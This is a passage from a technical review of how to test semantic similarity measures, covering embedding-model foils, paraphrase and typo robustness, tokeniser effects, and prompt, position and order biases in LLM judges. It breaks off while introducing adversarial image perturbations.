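Foils are slow to write by hand, and a language model asked to write them may change more than the tester wanted. *Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) edits a graph of the sentence's meaning instead of its words. A parser turns "The snake bites the tiger" into a graph with a node for the biting, linked to the snake as the biter and the tiger as the bitten. A rule then alters the graph, for example by swapping the two animals, and a generator turns the result back into a sentence, "The tiger bites the snake". Li and colleagues kept a foil only if a natural language inference model labelled it a contradiction of the original sentence with more than 90% confidence.

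The originals and their paraphrases came from two existing datasets, PAWS (1,737 triplets) and a collection of paraphrases written by ChatGPT (11,456 triplets). Two people checked 100 foils from each and found a changed meaning in 98% to 100% of them. They also rated 34% to 45% of the foils as less fluent than the original, which probably makes the test a little easier. For example, one foil changed the name "David Willetts" to "David Blankts", and a model could lower its score because of the garbled name without detecting the intended change.

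For n triplets of a sentence s, its paraphrase p and its foil f, the main measure is the share that the model orders correctly:

triplet accuracy = (1/n) Σ 1[score(s, p) > score(s, f)]

Li and colleagues tested 29 embedding models. The table shows how often, across the models, the foil scored at least as high as the paraphrase.

| Edit to the meaning | Example | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym | "earn more" becomes "earn less" | 31.0% |
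| Negation | "approve" becomes "disapprove" | 29.2% |
| Role swap | the snake and the tiger change places | 20.8% |
| Deletion of a detail | the sentence no longer mentions who was bitten | 10.3% |
| Hypernym (a more general word) | "penguins" becomes "birds" | 8.7% |

The low figure for hypernyms is surprising, because a more general word changes the meaning more subtly, which should make a foil harder to detect. Li and colleagues find the figure plausible because of this subtlety, but the filter is a likelier reason. A sentence with a more general word often doesn't contradict the original, so the filter removed most of the subtle cases, and hypernym foils made up only 5% of one dataset and 8% of the other. When Li and colleagues kept less clear-cut foils instead, the best model's triplet accuracy on the ChatGPT set fell from 82.0% to 72.6%.

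The failure rates also depend on the paraphrases. On average, a PAWS paraphrase shares 90% of its vocabulary with the original (by the Jaccard index), and a ChatGPT paraphrase shares 40%. LaBSE, a multilingual model, ordered 97.3% of the PAWS triplets correctly but only 55.3% of the ChatGPT ones. So the 29% for negation is the share of cases in which a negated copy scored higher than a particular rewording, not the share of negations that a model misses. Looser rewordings would have raised that figure.

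Buyers often choose an embedding model from the leaderboard of MTEB, the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, which averages results on tasks such as search, clustering and sentence similarity. The MTEB ranking had a rank correlation of only 0.54 with the ranking in Li and colleagues' test. Among the 29 models, cde-small-v1 ranked first on MTEB as of October 2024 but 19th on the foils, while sentence-t5-large ranked 16th on MTEB and first on the foils. A high MTEB rank is therefore weak evidence that a model separates a sentence from its opposite.

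### Rewording a whole benchmark

In *PTEB*, Frank and Afli (2025) tested the opposite requirement, that scores should hold when only the wording changes. The language model Gemma 3 27B paraphrases MTEB's test texts each time someone runs the benchmark, so embedding developers can't tune a model to the wording in advance. Frank and Afli ran the procedure six times with different random seeds, on 20 datasets covering 25 languages. The rewording was extensive, and turning an original into its paraphrase took word edits equal to about 81% of the longer text's length.

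People rated how well the paraphrases kept the meaning on a scale from 0 to 5, covering 50 pairs in each of eight languages, with two ratings per pair. The overall average was 4.05. Averages by language ranged from 3.34 for Hausa to 4.43 for Arabic, and 13% of the Hausa pairs received a 0. Only language models rated the English paraphrases, and the four models used, including Gemma itself, gave average ratings between 4.22 and 4.68.

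The average score of five embedding models fell by 2.72 points out of 100 across seven English tasks. On six multilingual datasets, with a partly different set of models, it fell by 1.21 points. The drop was 3.9 points for English sentence similarity and 5.8 for sorting bank customers' questions by topic. Larger models were not more stable. For example, the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 Embedding lost 4.2 points on sentence similarity, and the 8-billion version lost 5.0.

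Frank and Afli suggest that the models rely on shortcuts in wording and may be overfitted to MTEB. But faulty paraphrases could account for part of the drop. MTEB's similarity datasets come with human scores for the original pairs, and if Gemma drops a detail from one sentence, the old score no longer applies. In a small comparison of three paraphrasing models, Gemma changed the most words and caused the largest drop for four of the five embedding models, which is consistent with either explanation. The benchmark scores are aggregates, so they don't show how much any single pair's score changed.

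Paraphrasing did not change the ranking of the five models by average score. However, the best model changed on five of the nine English similarity datasets, sometimes by a margin of a few tenths of a point. A buyer choosing between two models for one kind of text would benefit from repeating the comparison on reworded samples.

### Edited claims and the double role of negation

Fact-checkers use embeddings to find out whether someone has already checked a claim. People alter claims as they share them, and the altered version should still lead to the same fact-check. In *When Claims Evolve*, Magomere, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) imitated six kinds of alteration: changed capitalization, typos and slang, negation, replaced names, rewrites by a language model, and translation into four dialects, such as Nigerian Pidgin. GPT-4o produced the edits and then checked them. In a human review, every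 edit it accepted was valid, but it accepted only 56% of the valid ones, so the test may lack some of the stranger edits that people make.

Magomere and colleagues measured the retrieval gap, the change in mean average precision over the first 20 results. Mean average precision is 100 when every relevant fact-check is at the top of the list. The figures below are in points and come from a collection that matches tweets with short verified claims.

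| Model | All capitals | Heaviest typos | One negation | All names replaced | Nigerian Pidgin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all-distilroberta-v1 | −35.4 | −13.9 | +1.8 | −5.4 | −6.6 |
| all-MiniLM-L12-v2 | 0.0 | −13.6 | +3.5 | −2.5 | −5.8 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.0 | −8.4 | +0.2 | −9.8 | −8.5 |
| sentence-t5-large | −9.9 | −5.4 | −27.2 | −5.4 | −3.2 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.9 |

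NV-Embed-v2, which is built on the language model Mistral-7B and is far larger than the other models, scored almost the same after the edits. But on a second collection, which matches tweets with full articles, replacing every name lowered its score by 13 points. It is debatable whether this drop is a fault. Magomere and colleagues treat changing "a Harvard study" to "an Oxford study" as harmless, but an article about Harvard might not settle a claim about Oxford.

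Although sentence-t5-large lost 27 points, it came first in Li and colleagues' test, where negation counts as a change in meaning and the similarity score should fall. When retrieving fact-checks, a sharp fall is oversensitive, because the same fact-check answers both "Covid-19 is only as deadly as the seasonal flu" and its denial. No single score can serve both purposes. The model all-MiniLM-L12-v2 shows the reverse pattern. It ordered only 56% of the ChatGPT triplets correctly, but it retrieved fact-checks slightly better after a negation than before.

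### Opposites in code and in captions

Programmers use similarity scores to search for code and find duplicates, but changing a single character in code can reverse a condition. In *How Small Transformation Expose the Weakness of Semantic Similarity Measures*, Nikiema, Djire and colleagues (2025) applied controlled changes to text and code and compared 18 measures. Some embedding methods rated opposites as similar in up to 99.9% of cases. Embedding methods gave dissimilar content scores of 0.82 to 0.99, while prompted language models gave clearly different meanings scores of 0.00 to 0.29. Some methods also occasionally rated opposites above synonyms. A stricter threshold can correct for scores that are high overall, but it cannot correct this ordering.

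Switching from Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two vectors, to cosine similarity improved the embedding methods' results by 24% to 66%. For vectors of length 1, ‖a − b‖² = 2 − 2 cos(a, b), so the two measures rank pairs in the same order. A gain this large must therefore come from differences in the vectors' lengths or from how distances were converted to scores. A tester can rule out both before attributing poor results to the model.

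Small text edits also affect models that compare captions with pictures. CLIP and similar models place images and texts in a shared embedding space, where cosine similarity measures how well a caption fits an image. Lee (2025), in *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models*, took 40,000 photographs with five human captions each and edited only the captions. The harmless edits mostly added phrases such as "a photo of", though some changed the word order or substituted synonyms. The meaning-changing edits replaced one object, colour or number with another. Lee reports the mean absolute change in score under harmless edits, the average fall in score after a meaning-changing edit, and how often the true caption outscored the false one.

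| Model | Drift, harmless edits | Fall, false edits | True caption higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.008 | 0.024 | 86.6% |
| EVA02-CLIP L/14 | 0.005 | 0.030 | 89.6% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 90.8% |
| SigLIP base (224 pixels) | 0.055 | −0.017 | 47.4% |
| SigLIP2 base | 0.041 | 0.008 | 64.9% |

CLIP scored the true caption above the edited one for 95.5% of object changes and 82.7% of colour changes, but only 66.5% of number changes. A wrong number lowered the score by only 0.004 on average, half as much as a harmless rewording changed it, so a threshold on this score could not reliably catch captions with the wrong count.

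SigLIP did no better than chance. Lee suggests that its training is the reason, because it grades each image–caption pair separately, whereas CLIP's training teaches the model to pick the right caption for each image from a batch. He did not test this explanation, and a larger SigLIP model with the same kind of training had a drift of just 0.013. The result is also odd because SigLIP classifies photographs well by comparing them with short texts that name each class, so it should be able to tell a caption about a dog from one about a cat. Lee used each model's official preprocessing, but an independent repetition would be worthwhile before anyone rejects SigLIP on this evidence.

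### Misspelt words and tokens

A language or embedding model doesn't read letters. A program called a tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and common words usually have a token of their own. It might keep "restart" whole but cut "restert" into "rest" and "ert", neither of which has much to do with restarting. Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, measured the effect on nine embedding models by replacing random characters or deleting random words. They then checked how well the similarity scores still matched human ratings. For a corruption rate ε, this quality followed a simple curve:

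quality kept = e^(−kε)

In all nine models, the rate k was between 1.41 and 1.57 for deleted words and between 5.68 and 8.70 for replaced characters. A model keeps about 93% of its quality when 5% of the words are deleted, but only 65% to 75% when 5% of the characters are replaced.

Part of that difference arises because misspellings are counted per character and deletions per word. If each character has a 5% chance of being wrong, about 23% of five-letter words contain an error. Deleting 23% of the words would leave about 71% of the quality, so a misspelling does roughly as much harm per damaged word as a deletion. That is still a poor result, because a human reader can work out a misspelt word but not a missing one.

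Differences between models are better evidence for the role of the tokeniser. Tao and colleagues found that models with the same tokeniser responded to character errors much more similarly than models with different ones, and that a model working directly on characters stayed steady. After they gave eight dissimilar models identical training, the spread between the models' curves fell from 14.3% to 2.8% for deleted words, but only from 29.7% to 13.0% for replaced characters. The tokeniser doesn't explain everything, though, because removing an important word still moved the embedding more than respelling one when both edits disturbed the tokens equally.

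Magomere and colleagues' test with capital letters shows the tokeniser's effect even more clearly. The tokenisers of all-MiniLM-L12-v2 and all-mpnet-base-v2 ignore case, so a claim in capitals produces the same tokens and the loss is zero. The tokeniser of all-distilroberta-v1 distinguishes case, and that model lost 35 points. NV-Embed-v2 also has a case-sensitive tokeniser, inherited from Mistral-7B, but lost only 0.6 points, which suggests that a large model with varied training text can learn to treat different token sequences as the same word.

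*TokSuite* (2025) reports a related pattern in language models, where tokenisers that keep whole words tend to be more vulnerable to typos than those that use smaller pieces. A typo such as "doctro" breaks up the single token for "doctor", whereas a word already split into several tokens keeps some of them.

### Shared words

A long-standing explanation for why "approve" and "disapprove" score as near-equals is that embeddings largely reflect which words two texts share. Tokens can't explain this result. *COSTRA 1.0* (2019) used LASER, an older multilingual model, to compare sentences with rewritten versions. Versions with the opposite meaning had an average similarity of 0.902 to the original, compared with 0.827 for paraphrases. Across the types of rewriting, average similarity correlated with spelling overlap at 0.934. Averaging within each type removes the variation between sentences,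 so the correlation is probably weaker for individual pairs.

Long sentences make the problem worse because one "not" is a small part of the whole. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example of more than forty words about university grants. Changing "may be available" to "may not be available" produced a sentence with a similarity of 0.98 to the original, while a near-copy with the same meaning scored 0.96. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) compares the distribution of scores for negated sentences with the distribution for lightly garbled ones. The overlap between the two ranged from 0.02, an almost clean separation, to 0.98, depending on the model and the data, and separation was poorer for longer sentences.

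*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) shows how the design of a test can make embeddings seem unable to represent negation at all. People change only a word or two to reverse an instruction, but they replace nearly every word to restate it. In Frias's material, reversals shared about 72% of their words with the original and full restatements about 6%. When he compared these directly, using nine set-ups of embedding models on two tasks, every reversal scored as more similar to the original than every restatement in 13 of the 18 comparisons.

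He then wrote paraphrases that shared as many words with the original as the reversals did. For the two best models, a randomly chosen paraphrase now scored higher than a randomly chosen reversal 79% to 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Several other models did little better than guessing. The samples are small, with ten pairs for each combination of meaning and overlap, and come from a single author. But the results are consistent with the gap between LaBSE's results on PAWS and on the ChatGPT paraphrases, two sets whose rewordings also differed greatly in how many words they shared with the originals.

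A tester should therefore report word overlap alongside the failure rate. Results on triplets that aren't matched for overlap predict how the model will perform in use, because real reversals share more words with the original sentence than real restatements do. Matched triplets test whether the model encodes any difference between reversals and restatements that better training or a different rule could exploit.

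Frias also found that, in a deployed system built on one of the weaker models, changing "must" to "should" and altering a quantity or unit caused the most serious failures, worse than those caused by negation. A test whose only meaning-changing edit is negation would miss these failures.

### What the training pairs contrast

Developers usually train embedding models on pairs of related texts, such as a question and its answer. Training moves the two embeddings closer together and away from those of other texts in the same batch. Most of those other texts are about different topics, so a model can identify the right pair by matching topics. A batch rarely contains both a sentence about restarting a pump and its negation, so training does little to separate their embeddings.

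Sentence-t5-large is the main evidence for this explanation. Its developers used natural language inference data, which pairs many sentences with a contradiction, and trained the model to give each sentence and its contradiction dissimilar embeddings. Magomere and colleagues suggest that this training made the model so responsive to negation, and its first place among 29 models on Li and colleagues' foils is consistent with that. But sentence-t5-large also differs from the other models in architecture and in the rest of its training data, and neither team isolated the effect of the contradictions by training the same model with and without them. Tao and colleagues' experiment with eight models shows that training can override differences in architecture, but they tested deleted words rather than negations.

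Some of the insensitivity to small edits may come from how a system uses the embeddings. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) examined the text embeddings of image-caption models by subtracting the embedding of "X" from that of "not X". The difference was about 31% as long as a full embedding and pointed in similar directions for different concepts, with an average cosine of 0.62. So the word "not" changes the embedding in a consistent way. But cosine similarity compares the embeddings as a whole, and the much larger part that represents X can outweigh this change. For such models, a rule that measures the negation part of the embedding separately might help even without retraining.

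## Testing language models that score similarity

Prompted language models usually react to negation more strongly than embedding models do, as the low scores in Nikiema and colleagues' comparison showed. But an LLM judge has no fixed formula for turning a difference in meaning into a number, so its score can depend on where in a document the difference lies, what surrounds it and how the prompt describes the scale. A tester therefore has to vary all of these as well as the texts.

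### One altered sentence in a passage

Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, varied the edit, its position and its surroundings in one experiment. They took English Wikipedia articles of at least 30 sentences and altered one sentence near the middle of each. Seven language models then compared the altered passage with the original and gave a whole number from 0 to 100. A program made three kinds of edit (the last example is invented):

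| Edit | What the program does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | inserts "not" at the main verb | "Caesar was a Roman general" becomes "Caesar was not a Roman general" |
| Replaced name | swaps a person, place, language or date for another from the same article | "its founder Ptolemy I Soter" becomes "its founder Cleopatra" |
| And/or swap | exchanges "and" and "or" | "by rail and sea" becomes "by rail or sea" |

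Each passage had zero to nine sentences before the altered sentence and zero to nine after it, giving 100 combinations. The surrounding sentences came either from the same article or from an unrelated one. Both passages in a pair shared the same surrounding sentences, so they differed only in the altered sentence. Seven models, three edits, two kinds of context and 100 combinations make 4,200 settings, and Aksoy and colleagues used at least 100 articles for each setting. They kept only articles that allowed all three edits, so a difference between edits can't come from a difference between articles.

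The design also accidentally had the models score some single-sentence pairs twice, because a passage with no surrounding sentences is the same whether its context is meant to be related or unrelated. Depending on the model, the two scores matched exactly for 19% to 70% of these pairs and differed by 2.5 to 10.8 points on average. Averaging over thousands of passages reduces this noise, but a live system that makes one call per pair has no such averaging.

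### The same order of edits on different scales

All seven models lowered the similarity score most for negation, less for a replaced name and least for an and/or swap, whether the context was related or unrelated. The size of the drop varied widely between models. The table compares GPT-4o, released in 2024, with the open model Gemma 4 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Its figures are for passages with their original context, except those for single sentences.

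| | GPT-4o | Gemma 4 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for a single sentence and its negation | 18 | 18 | 52 |
| Gap between and/or swaps and negations | 37 points | 15 points | 5 to 6 points |
| Largest extra penalty for an early edit | 5.3 points | 6.0 points | about 1 point at most |

These differences matter when a system applies a threshold. Suppose a publisher flags every pair of articles that scores 90 or more as near-duplicates. For passages of 15 to 19 sentences with one negation, GPT-4o scored 16% of pairs at 90 or above, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99% that high. If the publisher replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol and kept the same threshold, the system would flag about six times as many of these pairs.

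It isn't obvious which model is right. Two news stories that differ by one word are still copies, so the publisher might prefer GPT-5.6 Sol. A hospital comparing two versions of a treatment plan would want a low score, because the inserted "not" may be the only change that affects the patient. The prompt doesn't make clear which score is correct. Its lowest band, 0 to 25, is for documents with significantly different meaning, which fits a sentence and its negation, but the band's description also mentions different subject matter, and a sentence and its negation are about the same subject.

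Every edit in this experiment was intended to change the meaning, so the score should fall somewhat, but nobody collected human scores to show by how much. The results therefore can't be used to rank the seven models by accuracy, though they can show that a threshold chosen for one model doesn't transfer to another and that the score for the same edit varies with other factors. The experiment provides little evidence about oversensitivity because it included no typos or rewordings that should have left the score unchanged.

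The low scores for negation also do not prove that the models understood the negated sentences. The program always inserted the word "not", and Aksoy and colleagues point out that a model might treat any inserted negation as a major change. A tester could check for this by adding negations that preserve the meaning. A model that understands negation should rate "The pump is safe to restart" as much more similar to "The pump is not unsafe to restart" than to "The pump is not safe to restart".

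The automatic edits also contain some errors. For example, the program's language software labelled "the Ptolemaic dynasty" as a date, so it could have replaced the phrase with a year. Such mistakes add noise to the scores for replaced names, though a large sample reduces their effect.

### Length, position and context

A single altered sentence makes up less of a long passage than of a short one, so the score should rise with length. If a model lowered the score exactly in proportion to the share of altered sentences, a passage of k sentences would score

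100 × (k − 1) / k

which is 50 for two sentences, 90 for ten and about 95 for nineteen. All the models' average scores did rise with length. With the original context, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.7 Flash stayed above this line at every length, while GPT-4o fell below it at nearly every length. The formula is only a reference point, since one sentence can reverse the message of a whole page. But a threshold that catches a negation in a two-sentence note may well miss the same negation in a two-page report, and the tester should check both.

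The position of an edit is harder to justify as a reason for a different score. Aksoy and colleagues compared passages with the altered sentence in the first half to passages with it in the second half. GPT-4o and Gemma 4 gave lower scores when the edit came early, by averages of up to 5.3 and 6.0 points respectively. For the other five models, the difference was about one point or less in the original context. Some gaps were larger than these averages suggest. When GPT-4o scored passages with a negation, the distribution of scores for negations in the first sentence was up to 16.5 points away from the distribution for negations in the last.

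The altered sentence always came from the middle of the article, and only the number of sentences before and after it varied, so the result can't be explained by the extra weight a reader might reasonably give to an article's opening. A better defence is that later sentences often build on earlier ones, so an early "not" can contradict more of what follows. Gemma's bias did shrink when the surrounding text was unrelated and there was less to contradict. But most of the bias must depend on the prompt, because for negation it fell from 6.0 points to 0.9 when Aksoy and colleagues removed the scoring bands from the prompt and left the texts, with all their contradictions, unchanged.

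Unrelated context raised the average score in 19 of the 21 combinations of model and edit, by up to 9.7 points. The contradiction explanation fits this result well, since "O'Hare is not busier than Midway" clashes with an article that describes O'Hare as an airline hub but not with an article about the film *Goodfellas*. The increase was largest for negation, the edit most likely to create a contradiction. For Gemma 4 and Claude Sonnet 5, it was also concentrated in the lowest scores. The 10th percentile rose by 30 points for Gemma and 15 for Claude, while scores in the upper part of the range rose by 5 points or less.

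Human readers sometimes do the opposite and overlook a changed word because it fits the surrounding story. The comparison is loose, because those readers see only one text, while the models saw both versions side by side. Testing sentences taken out of their documents is therefore a poor substitute for testing whole documents. A company that compares newsletters, where unrelated items follow one another, may find that a changed fact lowers the score less than the same change would in a report on one subject.

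### The prompt as part of the instrument

An embedding model's scoring formula stays the same, but an LLM judge takes its definition of similarity and its scale from the prompt, so changing the prompt changes how similarity is measured. Aksoy and colleagues' main prompt divided the scale into four bands, each with a description: 0 to 25, 26 to 50, 51 to 75 and 76 to 100. When GPT-4o scored negations in their original context, 78% of its scores were next to a boundary between bands (25, 26, 50, 51, 75 or 76), so it mostly used six of the 101 possible values.

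This clustering makes a threshold of 76 particularly risky. Many pairs would score exactly 76 or one point below, so a drift of one point could change the decision. A tester can find such clusters by plotting the scores before choosing a threshold.

To see how much the prompt matters, Aksoy and colleagues gave Gemma 4 the same passages with three other prompts. One kept the definition of similarity but left out the bands. Another used six levels adapted from the Semantic Textual Similarity benchmark (STS), a standard set of sentence pairs scored by people. The top level is for texts that mean the same thing.

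| Prompt | Average score for negations | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| Four bands | 81 | and/or swaps scored 15 points higher than negations |
| No bands | 91 | the gap shrank to 7 points |
| Six STS levels | 64 | nearly half of the negations scored exactly 66 |

The order of the three edits stayed the same under all these prompts, and longer passages and unrelated context still raised the scores. Only the size of the effects changed. The STS prompt reserves scores of 84 and above for documents that are "completely equivalent", yet Gemma scored 75% of the and/or swaps in that range, most often at 98. This is close to a checkable error because, although some of these swaps are nearly harmless, a contract that requires "rent and deposit" is not equivalent to one that requires "rent or deposit".

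The remaining prompt was meant to make the score more objective. It instructed Gemma to list the facts in each document as triples, such as (Caesar; was; a Roman general). A program then computed the score as the overlap between the two lists (their Jaccard index, times 100). Gemma no longer produces the score directly, but the score still depends on which triples it lists.

Under the other prompts, documents compared with themselves scored 100 more than 99% of the time. With triples, they averaged 58 and scored below 50 over a third of the time. One document was the sentence "The half-built sloop was formally christened Stork on 25 May 1756". When Gemma listed its facts twice, one list attached the date to "the half-built sloop" and the other to "Stork". The program required an exact match, so the sentence scored 33 against itself, the score two lists get when each has two triples and only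 one matches.

Longer documents offer more chances for such mismatches. Identical documents averaged 71 when they had up to three sentences, but 53 when they had fourteen or more. This noise nearly hid the effect of the edits. An altered pair scored higher than an identical pair of the same length 37% to 41% of the time; if the edits had no effect, this would happen 50% of the time. More lenient matching or less random output from the model might help. Without comparing documents with themselves, a tester could have mistaken the formula for a stable measure that gives low scores.

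### Rewording and reversing the instructions

The comparison of prompts tested only Gemma, but other studies have varied the instructions given to LLM judges that rate or compare texts in general. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) measured agreement between verdicts with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.89 when the prompt stayed fixed and 0.24 when its wording varied. Verdicts were steadier on tasks with clear right answers (kappa of 0.47 to 0.69) than on subjective tasks (0.26 to 0.28).

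The reworded prompts had an embedding similarity above 0.93 to the original prompt. As with the filters for edited texts, a high score doesn't guarantee that the meaning is the same. Some of the lost agreement may therefore come from slight differences in meaning between the prompts, and a person should read them before attributing the loss to the judge.

Reversing the scale gives a cleaner test. If 5 might normally mean "same meaning" and 1 "unrelated", the reversed scale swaps the two descriptions, so a judge that follows them should give a 2 to a pair it used to give a 4. Subtracting the reversed score from 6 makes the two scores comparable. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) applied this test to seven LLM judges on five benchmarks, and compared each judge's disagreement between the two scales with its ordinary disagreement between repeated calls. All seven deviated from what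 the descriptions required, some much more than others.

Averaging the scores from the normal and reversed scales reduced the problem without lowering agreement with people. Suppose a pair should score 4, but the judge adds half a point to every score because it is biased toward high numbers. On the normal scale the pair gets 4.5. On the reversed scale it should score 2 but gets 2.5, which converts to 3.5. The average is 4, so the bias cancels out. A bias toward calling texts similar would not cancel out, because it raises the score on the normal scale and lowers it on the reversed one, so both scores are too high after conversion.

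The order in which a prompt lists the possible scores can affect which score a model gives. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) treats a list of described scores as a multiple-choice question and rotates the options so that each score appears equally often in each position. It found a significant preference for certain positions across six judges and four datasets, and the preferred positions differed between models. When a prompt asked for scores on several criteria, the order of the criteria also affected the scores. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes testing different labels for the scores and a different score for the reference answer in the prompt. The second test would apply to a similarity prompt that includes a scored example.

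A judge can also respond too little to its instructions. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) took 1,000 medical conversations, kept each conversation and answer the same, and reversed the criterion for judging the answer. The verdict should always reverse too, but it did so in only 16.8% of cases for answers written by Gemma and 32.2% for answers written by Llama. Some of the reversed criteria may not have been true opposites, because a small model, Mistral-7B, wrote them and the only check was a manual look at the pairs. Still, bad reversals are unlikely to explain most of the failures, which occurred in 83% and 68% of cases.

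To check whether a language model follows the definition of similarity in its prompt, a tester can give it a sentence and its negation with two different prompts. One prompt asks only about the topic, and the other asks whether both sentences make the same claim. The score should be high for the topic and low for the claim. If it hardly changes, the model is applying its own standard of similarity regardless of the prompt.

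### The numerical range

Multiplying by a constant converts scores between scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the scales are interchangeable in practice. Six language models and twelve graduate students scored the same items on all three scales. Both groups could use fractions, so coarser steps can't explain a difference between scales. The items covered six tasks, including rating the similarity of sentence pairs from the STS benchmark.

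The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if two sets of scores are identical and falls if one set is consistently higher or if the two sets order the items differently. Sentence similarity was one of the steadier tasks. Mistral 7B's similarity scores on the three scales had an intraclass correlation of 0.939, compared with 0.479 when it scored the quality of open-ended answers.

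Agreement between the average human score and the average model score also varied with the scale:

| Scale | All six tasks | Sentence similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 0.905 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 0.878 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 0.928 |

The study recommends a scale of 0 to 5 based on the combined result, but 0 to 100 was best for sentence similarity. This is only weak evidence for preferring 0 to 100, because the comparison with people used just 25 sentence pairs, and a gap of 0.02 could easily disappear with another 25. The 0 to 10 scale came last in both columns, so a tester who uses it out of habit should at least try another one.

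High agreement also depends on what the raters were told to judge. Li, Zhao and colleagues told both people and models to consider sentence structure and shared vocabulary as well as meaning, while Aksoy and colleagues' main prompt told models to ignore such surface features. "You can switch the pump back on" and "The pump is safe to restart" share few words, so the pair should lose points under the first instruction but almost none under the second. A drop in the score after rewording may therefore be an error under the second instruction but correct under the first.

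### Swapping the two items

A judge that finds duplicates should give the same score when the two documents change places. Cosine similarity always does, but an LLM judge reads a prompt from beginning to end and may not. To run the test, the tester scores each pair with item A first and again with item B first, several times each, and compares the averages:

order gap = average score with A first − average score with B first

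The tester needs the repeated calls because the scores from two single calls may differ by no more than the judge's ordinary noise. For a system with a threshold, the tester should also report the share of pairs whose decision flips after the swap.

Uprety, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Context Effects in Similarity Judgements in Large Language Models*, asked whether language models show the asymmetry that Tversky found in people. They had eight models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and several versions of Llama, rate the similarity of pairs of countries. They tested each model with three wordings of the question and four temperatures, which control how random a model's output is, for a total of 96 settings. They looked for settings where the average score was significantly higher when the less prominent country came first, as it was for people, and where this difference vanished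 when one prompt asked for both orders together.

Their results table lists eight such settings, although the text gives nine. About five of 96 tests would be significant at the 5% level by chance even if order had no effect, so this is weak evidence that any of the models shared the human asymmetry. It is not evidence that the models were symmetric either, because a test of the average misses changes that go up for some pairs and down for others. Every model gave some pairs different scores in the two orders, but sampling noise may account for some of these differences, since Uprety and colleagues did not report how much the scores varied when the order stayed the same.

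When one prompt asked for scores in both orders, GPT-4 and both Llama 3 models gave identical scores every time. However, the models had both questions in context, and a live system normally asks only one. An online shop's assistant might tell one customer that phone A is very similar to phone B, but give a lower score to another customer who names the phones in the opposite order.

All eight models are now old, and more recent swap tests concern related judgments rather than similarity scores. *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* did not vary the order of the two documents. *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) asked language models whether mathematical sentences contradict each other, a relation that is symmetric by definition. The answer depended on the order of the sentences for 49 of 495 pairs (about 10%).

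Forced choices are less stable. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) had models decide which of two passages was more relevant to a search query, then swapped the order of the passages. Depending on the model, the preference changed in about 24% to over 45% of cases. Random choices would change 50% of the time, so a single verdict from the least consistent models carried little information. Preferences that stayed the same in both orders were usually correct, so keeping only those and treating the rest as ties filters out arbitrary choices.

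The models' confidence doesn't reliably identify contradictory verdicts. In about 75% of the contradictory cases, the models' confidence was above 0.95 in both orders. On one of the collections, Gemma's average confidence was 0.979 when it was right and 0.964 when it was wrong. A system that accepts a single verdict whenever the confidence is high would accept most of the contradictory ones too.

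Newer models may still need these tests. GPT-5.6 Sol showed far less bias than GPT-4o towards differences early in a document, but *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans* reports that the order of evidence affects newer models more than their predecessors. The two studies measured different effects, so both results can be true. A team that changes its judge has to repeat the swap test with its own prompt and documents.

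## Finding the smallest image change that flips a judgment

The tests described so far use changes that a person or program chose in advance, such as a typo, an inserted "not" or a swapped order. With images, a tester can instead run a worst-case search, also called an adversarial attack. This suits images because pixel colours, unlike words, can change by tiny amounts, so an algorithm can calculate how each adjustment would move the score.

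### Why random noise misses the worst case

A 224 × 224 pixel image, a common input size for embedding models, has 150,528 colour values, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Suppose that nudging any one value moves a similarity score up or down by one millionth. Random noise pushes the score up about as often as down, so most of the effect cancels. The score typically drifts by only about 388 millionths (the square root of 150,528), or 0.0004. If every nudge is instead chosen to push the score towards flipping the judgment, the score moves by 0.15. Both changes alter the pixels by the same amount, and a person might not notice either.

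Real models don't respond as evenly as in this calculation, but the same basic problem limits random testing. If a thousand rounds of random noise cause no flip, we still learn little about the worst case, because almost no noise patterns line up with the harmful direction.

Everyday edits are easier to test because each type has a single adjustable setting. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested models from two families, CLIP and DINOv2 (an embedding model from Meta trained on images alone), on nine types of edit, including JPEG compression, brightness changes and several types of blur. Blur resembling frosted glass lowered the accuracy of one image classifier by 9.4%. For JPEG compression, five evenly spaced settings were enough to find nearly the full spread of the embeddings. A worst-case search has 150,528 settings, too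 many to sample this way, so it uses the gradient, a list of how fast the score changes as each colour value changes.

### Two ways to limit the size

Without a size limit, the search could replace the picture with another one. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers rescale these values to between 0 and 1. They then limit either the largest change to any value or the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

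| Limit | Rule | What it allows in a 224 × 224 image |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change of 4/255 | no colour value moves by more than 4 levels | a change of 4 levels everywhere |
| Euclidean length of 3 | the squared changes add up to at most 9 | a change of about 2 levels everywhere, or three pixels turned from black to white |

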